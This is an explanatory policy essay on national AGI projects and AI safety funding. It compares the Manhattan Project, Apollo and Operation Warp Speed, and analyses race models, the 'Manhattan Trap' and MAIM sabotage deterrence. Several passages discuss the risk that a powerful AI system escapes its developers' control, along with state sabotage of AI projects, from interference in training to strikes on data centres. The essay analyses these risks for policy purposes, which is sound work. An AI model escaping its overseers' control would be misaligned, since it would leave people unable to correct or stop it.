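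**Compute for safety work** is easier to buy, and few outsiders have enough. The largest Alignment Project grant is £1 million. At Berg and Ho's 2025 prices, a team that spent all of it on hardware could buy about 30 H100s, while a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 14,500. Renting would make the money go further for short experiments, and the fund also offers some computing time. But the team still couldn't study how dangerous behaviour arises while a large model is being trained. Time on public machines such as the Genesis Mission's could help. Coefficient Giving is already encouraging grantees to ask for more money for compute.

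There is **no agreed measure of success**, so it is hard to know whether public spending on AI safety is working. In November 2026 the AI Security Institute told Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, that there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A funder can count papers, or the failures a new method catches in today's models, but it can't tell how much a grant has reduced the chance of losing control of a future model. For the same reason, Jones's model uses guesses for the effect of spending.

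**Safety research can also advance capabilities.** In one of the three projects that the UK AI Security Institute chose to illustrate the Alignment Project, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose results should be easier to predict and steer. They will also test whether a change to the model's architecture makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, every developer will want it, including those who don't care about the safety benefits.

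Other projects carry less of this risk. Economists including Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying the rules and incentives around AI systems, which is unlikely to make the systems much stronger. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, falls somewhere in between. It is building an AI that proposes hypotheses and a checker that tests them, and it trains the checker to have as little agency (tendency to pursue its own goals) as possible. A good checker would be useful to science in general, including AI research. Refusing to fund any work with such side effects would rule out much of the most practical safety research, so it makes more sense to ask whether a project helps safety more than it speeds up everything else.

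Besides funding research, a country could spend on safety by accepting slower AI development and giving up some of the income. Most of the Covid-19 "spending" in Jones's analogy was of this kind, since it was output Americans gave up by staying at home. Slower development would cost a great deal and need hardly any new researchers.

### Which kinds of AI to pay for

The philosopher William MacAskill suggests that governments should also change the order in which AI abilities arrive. In *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, a rough note from Forethought dated January 2026, he applies this idea to plans for an international AI project. Most such plans would bring all frontier development inside the project, which would block the most helpful systems along with the most dangerous ones.

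MacAskill would restrict much less. He is most worried about AI that can automate AI research or chip design, because he thinks it would set off an intelligence explosion and could turn a small lead into a decisive one. He would also restrict AI that helps people make things like engineered pathogens. The project would have a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim at such abilities. Other companies could keep training large models, either with a permit or under a ban on those abilities. Inspectors could test models during training or work inside the companies.

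Under his proposal, governments would pay for AI that helps people cope with rapid change, such as tools for forecasting, policy analysis, ethical reasoning, finding agreements that benefit both sides, and teaching decision-makers quickly. He suggests grants, prizes, public development and advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet if it meets a stated standard. Prizes and commitments work well when success is measurable. Anyone can score a forecasting system against what later happens, but scoring an alignment method is much harder.

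Rival countries could benefit too. If the United States and China both had AI that was good at finding acceptable treaties, each would benefit from the other having it. MacAskill also expects outsiders to feel less need to race if they can use many advanced systems without building their own.

Britain's October 2026 package already comes close to the funding half of this idea. Besides the money for the AI Security Institute, HM Treasury announced £165 million for using AI against biological threats, £60 million for AI cyber defences and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure. These projects need biologists and security engineers more than alignment researchers, so the staff shortage affects them less. They would also be useful if AGI took much longer than expected, but they do little to keep a powerful system under its developers' control.

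Restricting the dangerous abilities is harder. A reader of MacAskill's note objects that it would be difficult to define exactly when an AI can do AI research by itself. MacAskill replies, in effect, that fraud is illegal even though no law can list every form of it. But fraud is usually a side activity for a company, whereas software is one of the main things AI customers pay for, and a model that writes it well is already some way towards doing AI research.

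MacAskill also assumes that companies could make large profits without automating AI research and so would have little reason to cheat. But in Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, recursive self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. A restriction that also bound those rivals would remove some of that pressure, but a company that cheated successfully would gain far more than MacAskill assumes.

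MacAskill concedes that outsiders might train a permitted model further until it had forbidden abilities. Publishing the weights would make this easy. Even without further training, some helpful abilities can also be used to do harm. Britain's new infrastructure centre will need AI that finds flaws in the software of power stations and hospitals, and an attacker could use the same AI to break into them. Paying for the defensive use therefore doesn't remove the need to control who else can use the model, and defenders have to repair the flaws before somebody else finds them.

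## What do earlier state projects show?

Governments have paid for powerful technologies and tried to control them before. People who want a national AGI project usually cite one of three successful American programmes: the Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon landings, and Operation Warp Speed, which helped produce Covid-19 vaccines in under a year. All three eventually moved fast, but they handled safety and oversight very differently.

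### The Manhattan Project

The American bomb programme began slowly. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter telling President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible, and Roosevelt set up a committee. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) describes the project as stuck for the next three years in a badly run committee with few resources. In 1941 British scientists sent over a report explaining how a bomb could work. Lyman Briggs, the committee's head, filed it away without showing it to his own scientists, and nobody knew until Mark Oliphant, a physicist from the British programme, flew over to ask why the Americans hadn't replied. The government committed seriously in September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. It had spent about $15 million over the previous three years, and it spent more than a hundred times as much over the next three.

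A delay of that length would matter a great deal if AGI were only a year or two away. Once Groves had the money, he sped up the work by funding several approaches at once. His teams worked on both a uranium bomb and a plutonium bomb, and on several ways of enriching the uranium. The United States used the two kinds of bomb within three days of each other.

Groves kept the project secret from nearly everyone, including politicians whose job was to oversee it. In 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who was leading an inquiry into waste in war spending, asked about the plutonium plant at Hanford. The war secretary asked him to drop the matter, and he did. Truman learned little more as vice-president. He got his first full briefing on 25 April 1945, 13 days after Roosevelt's death made him president and just over three months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

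The scientists had little more say. Roosevelt had Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research, tell them not to discuss or suggest policy. Ord thinks this was a big mistake, because much of the best thinking about the bomb's consequences came from scientists. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned Truman to give Japan an informed chance to surrender before using the bomb. The petition had to go through James Byrnes, the incoming secretary of state, who opposed it, and it never reached Truman.

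The Manhattan Project's secrecy was more effective against American politicians than against Soviet intelligence. Soviet scientists guessed that there was a bomb project when well-known physicists stopped publishing, and by one Soviet estimate spies passed on about 10,000 typed pages. Historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet Union one to two years. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most damaging spies, came to Los Alamos with the British scientists after Britain and the United States merged their programmes. But the merger also sped up the work, and Ord thinks the Americans would probably not have finished the bomb during the war without the British scientists.

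Based on this, Ord expects key ideas in AI to reach rivals between two months and two years after a breakthrough, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos. A project that planned to pull ahead before working on safety might lose its lead too soon, so he wants safety research done alongside the rest of the work. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who wants a national project partly because it could use its lead to work on safety. Ord concedes, though, that the Soviet Union had unusual advantages, such as recruits in Western universities who spied out of conviction.

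### The calculation nobody outside could check

In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller, one of the project's physicists, suggested that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the fire would spread around the world. Physicists compared the energy such reactions would release with the energy that would escape as radiation, and found that the losses would always be greater, so the fire would die out. Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the air would ignite. According to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, later said that physicists knew before the first test that the fire would not spread.

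The project therefore took an extreme risk seriously and got the answer right. Ord is less reassured, because secrecy ruled out external review and the scientists badly wanted their country to have the bomb. He compares the calculation about the atmosphere with the Castle Bravo test of 1954, when American scientists expected an explosion of 5 megatons and got one three times as large because they had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing. They had spent longer on the Castle Bravo calculation than on the one about the atmosphere, and they knew more by then. Ord suggests that the wartime project could at least have asked a second team to do the work independently and another to argue against going ahead.

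A classified AGI project could adopt both suggestions without revealing secrets. But it would face a harder problem than the physicists, who had equations that could settle their question. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for whether a new model will escape its developers' control.

### Carrying on after Germany's defeat

Many of the Manhattan Project's scientists had joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb. By late 1944 American investigators had established that Germany was nowhere near having one, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project. Almost everyone else stayed, and the first test took place on 16 July 1945, more than two months after Germany surrendered.

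The war with Japan gave the project another purpose, and many officials expected an invasion to kill far more people than the bombs would. Institutional momentum seems to have helped keep the project going too. Szilard recalled Byrnes saying that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars. The leaders of a national AGI project founded to beat China might also find new reasons to continue it if China fell behind, particularly after spending several hundred times as much.

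### Apollo and the fire of 1967

President Kennedy publicly announced Apollo's goal in 1961, which was to land a man on the Moon and bring him home by the end of the decade. NASA, a civilian agency, managed the programme, but private contractors did most of the work. At its height the programme employed about 400,000 people, and some 20,000 companies and universities took part.

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts died when fire broke out in their capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The cabin was full of pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, which makes ordinary materials burn fiercely. The hatch opened inwards, so the pressure held it shut. NASA had not classed the test as hazardous, because the rocket was not fuelled.

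A review board published its findings in April, and Congress held hearings. Senators learned that more than a year before the fire, an internal NASA review had harshly criticised the company building the capsule. NASA then fitted a hatch that opened outwards in seconds, replaced much of the flammable material, and filled the cabin with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen on the launch pad. Congress set up a permanent safety panel to advise NASA. No American crew flew for about 20 months after the fire, but NASA still met Kennedy's deadline.

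Apollo is good evidence that a state project can stop in the middle of a race, fix what went wrong and carry on. Its openness didn't prevent the Apollo 1 fire, but it made the failings hard to hide afterwards. An AGI project could learn in the same way from an accident that people noticed and survived, but not from one that ended with the system out of anyone's control.

### Apollo as a model for AGI

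Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that Apollo is a better model for an AGI programme than the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former US diplomat, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They expect AGI to be useful in countless fields, so the country that uses it most widely will gain the most. They reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that would win a contest just by existing. They also argue that people adopt technology they trust, and that a secret military programme would make them suspicious. Their example is American nuclear power, which by their count caused 11 deaths in 70 years but is still associated with bombs. They doubt that the United States would win a contest of scale, because China builds power stations much faster.

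One of their programme's seven aims is research on safety and security. The others are to spread AI through the economy, develop civilian uses such as personalised education and health care, fund technical approaches that companies neglect, collect data on how experts solve problems, expand electricity generation, and use diplomacy to avoid a militarised race with China.

The argument about trust is a good one, but openness was less risky for Apollo than it would be for AGI. A foreign engineer who read about the Saturn V still needed the industry to build one, whereas anyone who obtains the weights of an AGI model needs only enough chips to run it. Chessen and Martell want valuable models protected from theft, but they also think that trying to keep AGI knowledge secret would probably fail and would hold back American progress. They leave open the hardest decision the programme would face,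 which is what parts of a dangerous system to share.

Apollo was also part of a rivalry. Kennedy chose the Moon because he thought the United States could beat the Soviet Union there. The contest stayed fairly harmless because the country that came second would lose prestige but not security. Giving an AGI programme a peaceful name wouldn't persuade Chinese officials that China could come second in AGI without risking its security.

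### Operation Warp Speed

Warp Speed, which began in May 2020, backed six main vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, to improve the chance that at least one would succeed. US regulators eventually authorised four of the six, the first two in December 2020. The government also paid for factories and doses before the trials had finished, so a company whose vaccine failed would not bear the whole loss. Pfizer took no federal money for development but had an advance order for 100 million doses at $1.95 billion, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine.

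That condition mattered because the regulator, the Food and Drug Administration, was not part of the programme, so Warp Speed's managers could fund faster development without deciding whether the vaccines were safe. In October 2020 the agency told companies to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the final dose before applying for authorisation. The White House had resisted this rule, which made authorisation before the November election practically impossible, but the agency prevailed.

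In *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025), the economist and AI entrepreneur Sebastien Laye proposes that the government define the target, set the benchmarks and tests, fund a few ambitious projects, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from foreign spies. He is certain that within a year this would produce an AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. His plan leaves out the separate regulator, the part of Warp Speed that did most for safety, so the body that wanted the quick result would also write the tests.

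Vaccine approval would be difficult to copy for AI, because an AI regulator would have no safety test as conclusive as a vaccine trial. A trial compares how many people fall ill with and without the vaccine, so the regulator has clear evidence for refusing a bad one.

### What the forecasters expected

Laye took his target, and some of his argument, from a forecasting exercise by Anderson-Samways and Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a US think tank. Their paper, *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development*, defines "AIR-10" as AI that makes leading teams' research on algorithms ten times faster. They asked how likely the US government was to lead the project that first built AIR-10, assuming this happened in the United States by the end of 2035. To count as leading, the government had to decide when training started and stopped, and acquire the finished model.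 Oversight with the power to halt training would not be enough.

Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy took part in a three-hour online workshop. They made private estimates, saw one another's figures and reasons, looked at historical data, argued, and estimated again. Their average answer was 34 per cent. The policy experts were at 40 per cent and the forecasters at 28. The average 90 per cent interval ran from 11 to 61 per cent, so the participants were far from sure of their own numbers. They divided the 34 per cent as follows:

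| Form of government-led project | Probability |
|---|---|
| Consortium of several laboratories | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| Government laboratory | 4% |
| Company nationalised partway through | 4% |
| Company acting under legal compulsion | 3% |

A probability of one in three does not show that a second Manhattan Project was infeasible, although Laye writes that the exercise "confirmed" this. The participants thought the most likely form was a consortium under government leadership, which is also the form that most resembles the original project. They were asked only to predict what would happen, not to judge what would be safe.

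Four workshop participants thought AIR-10 might arrive too soon for a slow-moving government to organise a project. The recent forecasts of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 strengthen that argument. Three thought a serious Chinese challenge would make a project more likely. Washington's growing role as gatekeeper for new models, which hardly anyone expected in 2025, probably also makes a project more likely than it looked then. Gatekeeping alone would not meet the workshop's definition of a project, however. Discussion changed few minds, and participants' first estimates closely predicted their final ones.

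### How well do the comparisons fit?

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Warp Speed | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Known: a working bomb | Known: a return trip to the Moon | Known: a vaccine that passes trials | Open: no agreed threshold |
| Expertise at the start | Universities, including many refugees from Europe | NASA, the armed forces and aerospace firms | Drug companies and public laboratories | Mostly a few private developers |
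| Private capital | Almost none | Little | Considerable, with the state taking on much of the risk | Hundreds of billions of dollars a year |
| Copying the result | Needs huge plants, even with the design | Needs a rocket industry | Needs specialised factories | Needs only chips, once someone has the weights |
| Is success itself dangerous? | Yes | No | No, because a harmful vaccine counts as a failure | Possibly |

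Managers can tell when to stop if a project has a known goal. Apollo's engineers knew they had succeeded when the astronauts returned home, and Warp Speed's officials could wait for trial results. An AGI project would have no such endpoint. If its first system could do AI research, there would be a more capable one to build next, and somebody would have to decide to stop while the work was going well.

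Expertise and capital both make a government takeover harder than it was in 1942. The nuclear physicists worked in universities and had no companies bidding for them, whereas AI researchers can resign and join another company. Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, argues that political economy separates AI from the Manhattan Project, since private finance drives the present race. He cites a colleague's observation that winding down the bomb project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping AI development might, and a government that feared a crash would have a reason unrelated to foreign rivals to keep its own project going.

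The last row of the table matters most for safety. Apollo and Warp Speed have the better records on oversight, but in both the danger came from failure, so managers who wanted the project to succeed also had good reason to want a capsule that didn't burn or a vaccine that didn't harm people. An AGI project could succeed and still produce something dangerous. Among these cases, only the Manhattan Project carried that risk, and it was also the one that shut out scientists, legislators and the vice-president.

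Gibbons argues that three parts of the nuclear analogy need closer scrutiny: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project label itself. She finds the comparison of command and control partly useful, since in both cases one person can carry enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. Some nuclear-armed countries, however, require more than one person to agree to a launch.

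The nuclear analogy is limited because AI causes harm differently. A nuclear launch kills people directly and within about half an hour, whereas a released model does its damage later, through people who misuse it on a large scale. Gibbons quotes two other experts who find no nuclear equivalent to releasing a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. Rules for guarding a few weapons are therefore of little use for a product with a billion users. They fit better while a model is unreleased and in one place, which is also when a national project would have custody of it. Gibbons wants the US government to gain time to deal with the threats. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, also put domestic government first, arguing that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

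### What a few successes can prove

Three successes would be weak evidence even if the projects were chosen at random. If state projects succeeded only 37 per cent of the time, three random ones would all succeed in about one case in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so three successes are just compatible with a success rate that low. But people remember these three because they worked, and a list made that way would look the same whether most such projects succeed or hardly any do.

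The historical data in the forecasting workshop have a similar limit. Anderson-Samways and Delaney collected 35 American innovations and found that the government led 78 per cent of the megaprojects but only 23 per cent of the notable AI developments. Since almost everything on the list got built, the figures show who tends to lead successful projects. They suit a forecast that assumes somebody will build the system, but they don't show how likely a government's own attempt is to succeed.

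Ord counts five powers that tried to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War, and only the Americans, with British help, finished in time. Germany started early and was about three months ahead of the United States on one important reactor experiment. But its scientists wrongly concluded from their measurements that graphite was unsuitable for reactors, and never found the mistake. They had to rely on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The Nazis had also driven out many of the country's best physicists. Money was not the main obstacle, since Germany spent more on its V-2 rockets than the United States did on the Manhattan Project.

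Apollo had a failed twin as well. The Soviet Union's Moon rocket, the N1, was lost on all four of its test flights.

Japan's Fifth Generation project was closer in subject to AGI. In 1982 the trade ministry began a ten-year programme to build computers that could reason, and it eventually spent more than 50 billion yen. Its engineers produced working machines, but ordinary commercial computers soon overtook them, and the logic-based approach to AI that the ministry had backed never led to general reasoning. Groves and the managers of Warp Speed had paid for several methods because they did not know which would work. A government that merged all its AI developers into one project would have to take care to keep funding several approaches, since its leaders might well settle on one and have no competitor to show them that it was wrong.

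## Would a single national project slow the race or speed it up?

A government that merged its AI developers into one project would end the race between them. But foreign rivals might respond by going faster, and that could reduce safety by more than ending the domestic race had improved it.

### A model of racing teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, treated an AI race as a game between teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. It has four ingredients:

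- The number of teams, *n*.
- Capability, *c*. Each team gets a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, *μ*. A high *μ* means that skill matters much more than risk-taking.
- Safety, *s*. This is the only thing a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- Enmity, *e*. At 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds. At 1, a rival's success would be as bad for it as a disaster.

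The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. But with probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and then the cut only adds risk, at an expected cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

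*s* = *μ* / (*e* × *n*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Two teams each choose 0.5, which lowers the chance to 50 per cent. A single team has no rivals, so it chooses complete safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when the teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

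| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing how far along rivals are makes the race more dangerous, because a team just behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. The leader can see this too, and cuts its own safety to stay ahead. Countries that spy on each other's laboratories are probably closest to the case in the right-hand column.

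The table also suggests how a merger could fail to reduce the risk. Suppose four American companies and one Chinese developer are racing with an enmity of 0.5, and everyone knows how capable the others are. If the four companies merge and nothing else changes, the chance of disaster falls from 67 to 42 per cent. But if the merger turns a commercial contest into a national one and enmity doubles, the chance stays at 67 per cent.

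Having fewer teams does not always reduce risk. If skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many rivals. With *μ* = 6 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is about 2 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

The percentages are useful for comparing cases, not for forecasting. In the model, a merged team is no more capable than any one of its parts, and every team dislikes every other equally, whereas American companies presumably fear China more than they fear each other. The race also happens all at once, so no team can slow down after building a lead, attack a rival's project, or do research that makes safety easier to achieve. Armstrong and colleagues mention that teams might agree to take more precautions, but they don't model such agreements.

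### What a longer lead could buy

When every team knows every team's capability, the winner's safety level in the model equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between them. Against a bitter enemy (an enmity of 1), a winner that leads by 0.3 has a safety level of 0.3, and one that leads by 0.6 has a safety level of 0.6. Aschenbrenner argues similarly for using part of a lead for alignment work, but he measures the lead in time rather than capability.

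Forethought's research note on a single Western project explains how a merger might lengthen the lead. Pooling the companies' compute would speed up American development, and with no domestic competitor, the project would be freer to pause later. The best time to pause would be between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the systems first become an existential danger and safety work is particularly valuable.

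But a merger could shorten the lead in several ways. China might merge its own developers, perhaps more efficiently than the United States. It might also try to hold the Americans back, for example by blockading Taiwan. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies it replaced, and with fewer independent teams it might have fewer new ideas.

A rival's response can easily cancel the gains from a merger. Suppose that without a merger, American companies would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese companies in 32. The invented speed-ups below illustrate how the lead would change.

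| American pace | Chinese pace | US reaches AGI | China reaches AGI | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Month 24 | Month 32 | 8 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | Unchanged | Month 16 | Month 32 | 16 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.33 times as fast | Month 16 | Month 24 | 8 months |
| 1.5 times as fast | 1.5 times as fast | Month 16 | Month 21.3 | 5.3 months |
| 1.2 times as fast, because of bureaucracy | 1.5 times as fast | Month 20 | Month 21.3 | 1.3 months |

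A Chinese speed-up of one third would cancel the gain in the American lead. If China matched the American speed-up, so that both countries went 1.5 times as fast, the lead would be shorter than before. Even if China did not speed up at all, the project would have to use eight months of its 16-month lead to avoid finishing earlier than the companies would have. Those months might still be more useful than the ones it had cut from development, because researchers would have a nearly finished system to study.

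The case for the merger also depends on the alternative. In an earlier example, an American company led its nearest domestic competitor by only one month, so it could safely give up only one month. A merged project could give up more than that in every row of the table, though only slightly more in the last. But a regulator that slowed all the American companies together could use the full eight months, and it would not provoke China by founding a national project. The merger gives more time than effective regulation only if China speeds up by less than a third.

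Forethought doubts that domestic competition is wholly bad for safety. Rival companies have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. They also have reasons to build safer products, if customers want them and can tell the difference. Customers can probably tell when a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but they can't judge whether a future model will stay under control, so competition gives companies the least reward for preventing the worst failures. Merging the companies wouldn't remove competition completely, since teams inside one project can race each other.

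Forethought concludes that a single American project's overall effect on the race is unclear, but guesses that it would probably intensify racing between the United States and China. That guess could be wrong if China lacked the chips to respond, if the American merger went unusually smoothly, or if regulating separate companies proved hopeless.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who accepts the usual reasons for a race to superintelligence should conclude that the race defeats its own purpose. They don't try to show that those reasons are true. Their argument goes like this:

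1. A race makes sense only if superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and only if governments know this.
2. A decisive advantage would mean being able to defeat even countries with nuclear weapons. Rival governments would therefore see the project as a threat to their survival, and would have good reason to attack it before it was finished.
3. The project could avoid an attack if its rivals didn't understand the stakes, but then they wouldn't be racing. It could try to hide its progress, but something that large is hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but this would require a race so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.
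4. To get so far ahead before others could react, the winner's AI would have to improve extremely fast. That would leave its developers very little time to work out how to control it.
5. If they did keep control, a few people would have overwhelming power inside their own country as well as abroad.
6. Every country should therefore prefer a world in which nobody builds superintelligence to one in which everybody races.

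Better security doesn't solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep up by stealing the project's results have more reason to attack.

Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma. In their example, each of two countries gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table swaps the 2 and the 0, but their explanation only works in this order.) Each country does best by holding back if the other does, and by racing if the other races.

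Suppose one country thinks there is a probability *p* that the other will hold back. Its expected payoff is 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from racing. Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11 per cent. This is why Katzke and Futerman think verification could be far from perfect and still allow cooperation.

The result holds only if winning alone is worth less than mutual restraint. If a government valued winning alone at 12 instead of 2, racing would be worth 1 + 11*p*, which is more than 10*p* however much it trusted its rival. The game would then be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

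The best reply to Katzke and Futerman's "Manhattan Trap" is that a government could well think winning is worth the risk. It might trust its own engineers to control superintelligence, doubt that its rival's could, and see its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction. Their own paper gives an example, in which American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they don't. If the officials consider a Chinese superintelligence as bad as one out of control, they will build their own and accept the smaller risk.

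Katzke and Futerman answer that a race has other dangers. If the American project also had a 15 per cent chance of provoking a disastrous war, the chance of avoiding both dangers would be 0.9 × 0.85, or about 77 per cent. The total risk of racing would then be about 23 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for holding back. An inspection system that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would also make restraint the better choice, even without the risk of war. The argument shows that a government can't justify a race by its fear of China alone, though it doesn't prove that racing is irrational.

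It also doesn't apply to more modest aims. Someone who wants the United States to have better AI than China, for its economy or for ordinary military use, doesn't need to assume a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman accept this and say a country can pursue general technological leadership without racing to superintelligence.

They hope verification will be possible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres, which satellites can see and which differ from those used for most civilian AI. They admit in a footnote that better algorithms could change this. Kaplan's disclosure that most 2026 Claude models needed relatively little compute suggests that algorithms are already making satellite images less informative. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, have since used a formal model to argue that self-interest could lead countries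 to a moratorium. A moratorium would also need a way to detect cheating.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A country that fell behind could also try to sabotage its rival's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) opposes an American Manhattan Project and argues that any country that tries to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. It calls the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Sabotage might begin with hidden interference in training, continue with open cyberattacks and end with missile strikes on data centres. Climbing this "escalation ladder" gradually would give the other side chances to back down.

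The name recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other would retaliate. Under MAIM, however, a country would strike before its rival finished the project. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that the trigger could be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They expect the recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to stop it. They also consider AI projects easy targets, because the data centres are too big and hot to bury easily, most laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips is fragile.

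A single national project would make an even clearer target, since it would signal a bid for dominance and put the most important work in fewer places. Protecting it well could also make an attack more likely. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, writes that people who favour MAIM might want to avoid the highest level of security, the SL5 that Nevo wants the state to provide. A rival that can watch a project and hack into it has less need to bomb it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, similarly argues that mutual deterrence would slow both sides down but become dangerously unstable if AI projects resisted every form of sabotage except missiles.

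Critics of MAIM mostly doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that a nuclear attack is unmistakable, whereas AI improves in small steps. A developer could therefore approach superintelligence without giving its rival an obvious moment to strike. The saboteur would also have to fear retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

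Rivals might not see enough to know when to act. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists visibility and each side's ability to sabotage the other as conditions for a stable stand-off. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's inventors admit. Inspections would help, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that MAIM's case for them is circular. A country is supposed to win inspections by threatening sabotage, but it needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

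MIRI also expects sabotage to delay a project, not stop it. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games about superintelligence, players for the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. A government that expects to dominate the world might accept a delay, so its rival would have to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI would prefer to set limits much earlier, on advanced chip factories or on the amount of compute in one place, which are easier to watch.

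Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from building superintelligence and would exist whether or not anyone had a theory of deterrence. They think vague limits can deter, as vague limits on cyberattacks against power grids already do. They also argue that even sabotage that only delays a project could be useful, because the developer would have to spend time and money on protection and might choose less provocative methods. A slower race gives everyone more time, but that time might be less useful than a pause of the same length, because engineers repairing a damaged data centre are not doing alignment research and a government under attack would probably share less about its systems.

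Delaney estimates the probabilities in this argument. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he puts the chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months at 60 per cent, and if that happens, the chance that the United States will back down at 60 per cent. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. His figures also imply a 17 per cent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) of the most dangerous outcome, in which China attacks and the United States carries on regardless. These are one analyst's guesses, but the 17 per cent would have to be much lower for him to think deterrence safe.

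Some researchers at RAND would rather make countries better able to withstand a rival's success. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want to deter conflict through resilience, drawing on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. A country confident that it could survive coming second has less reason to race or to attack the leader.

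### How would China respond?

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026) is the most recent full statement of the case against racing. The three risks are that the United States loses the race, that the race causes a war, and that people lose control of the winning AI. Rendall and colleagues think the last is the worst, and that analysts of international relations have paid too little attention to it.

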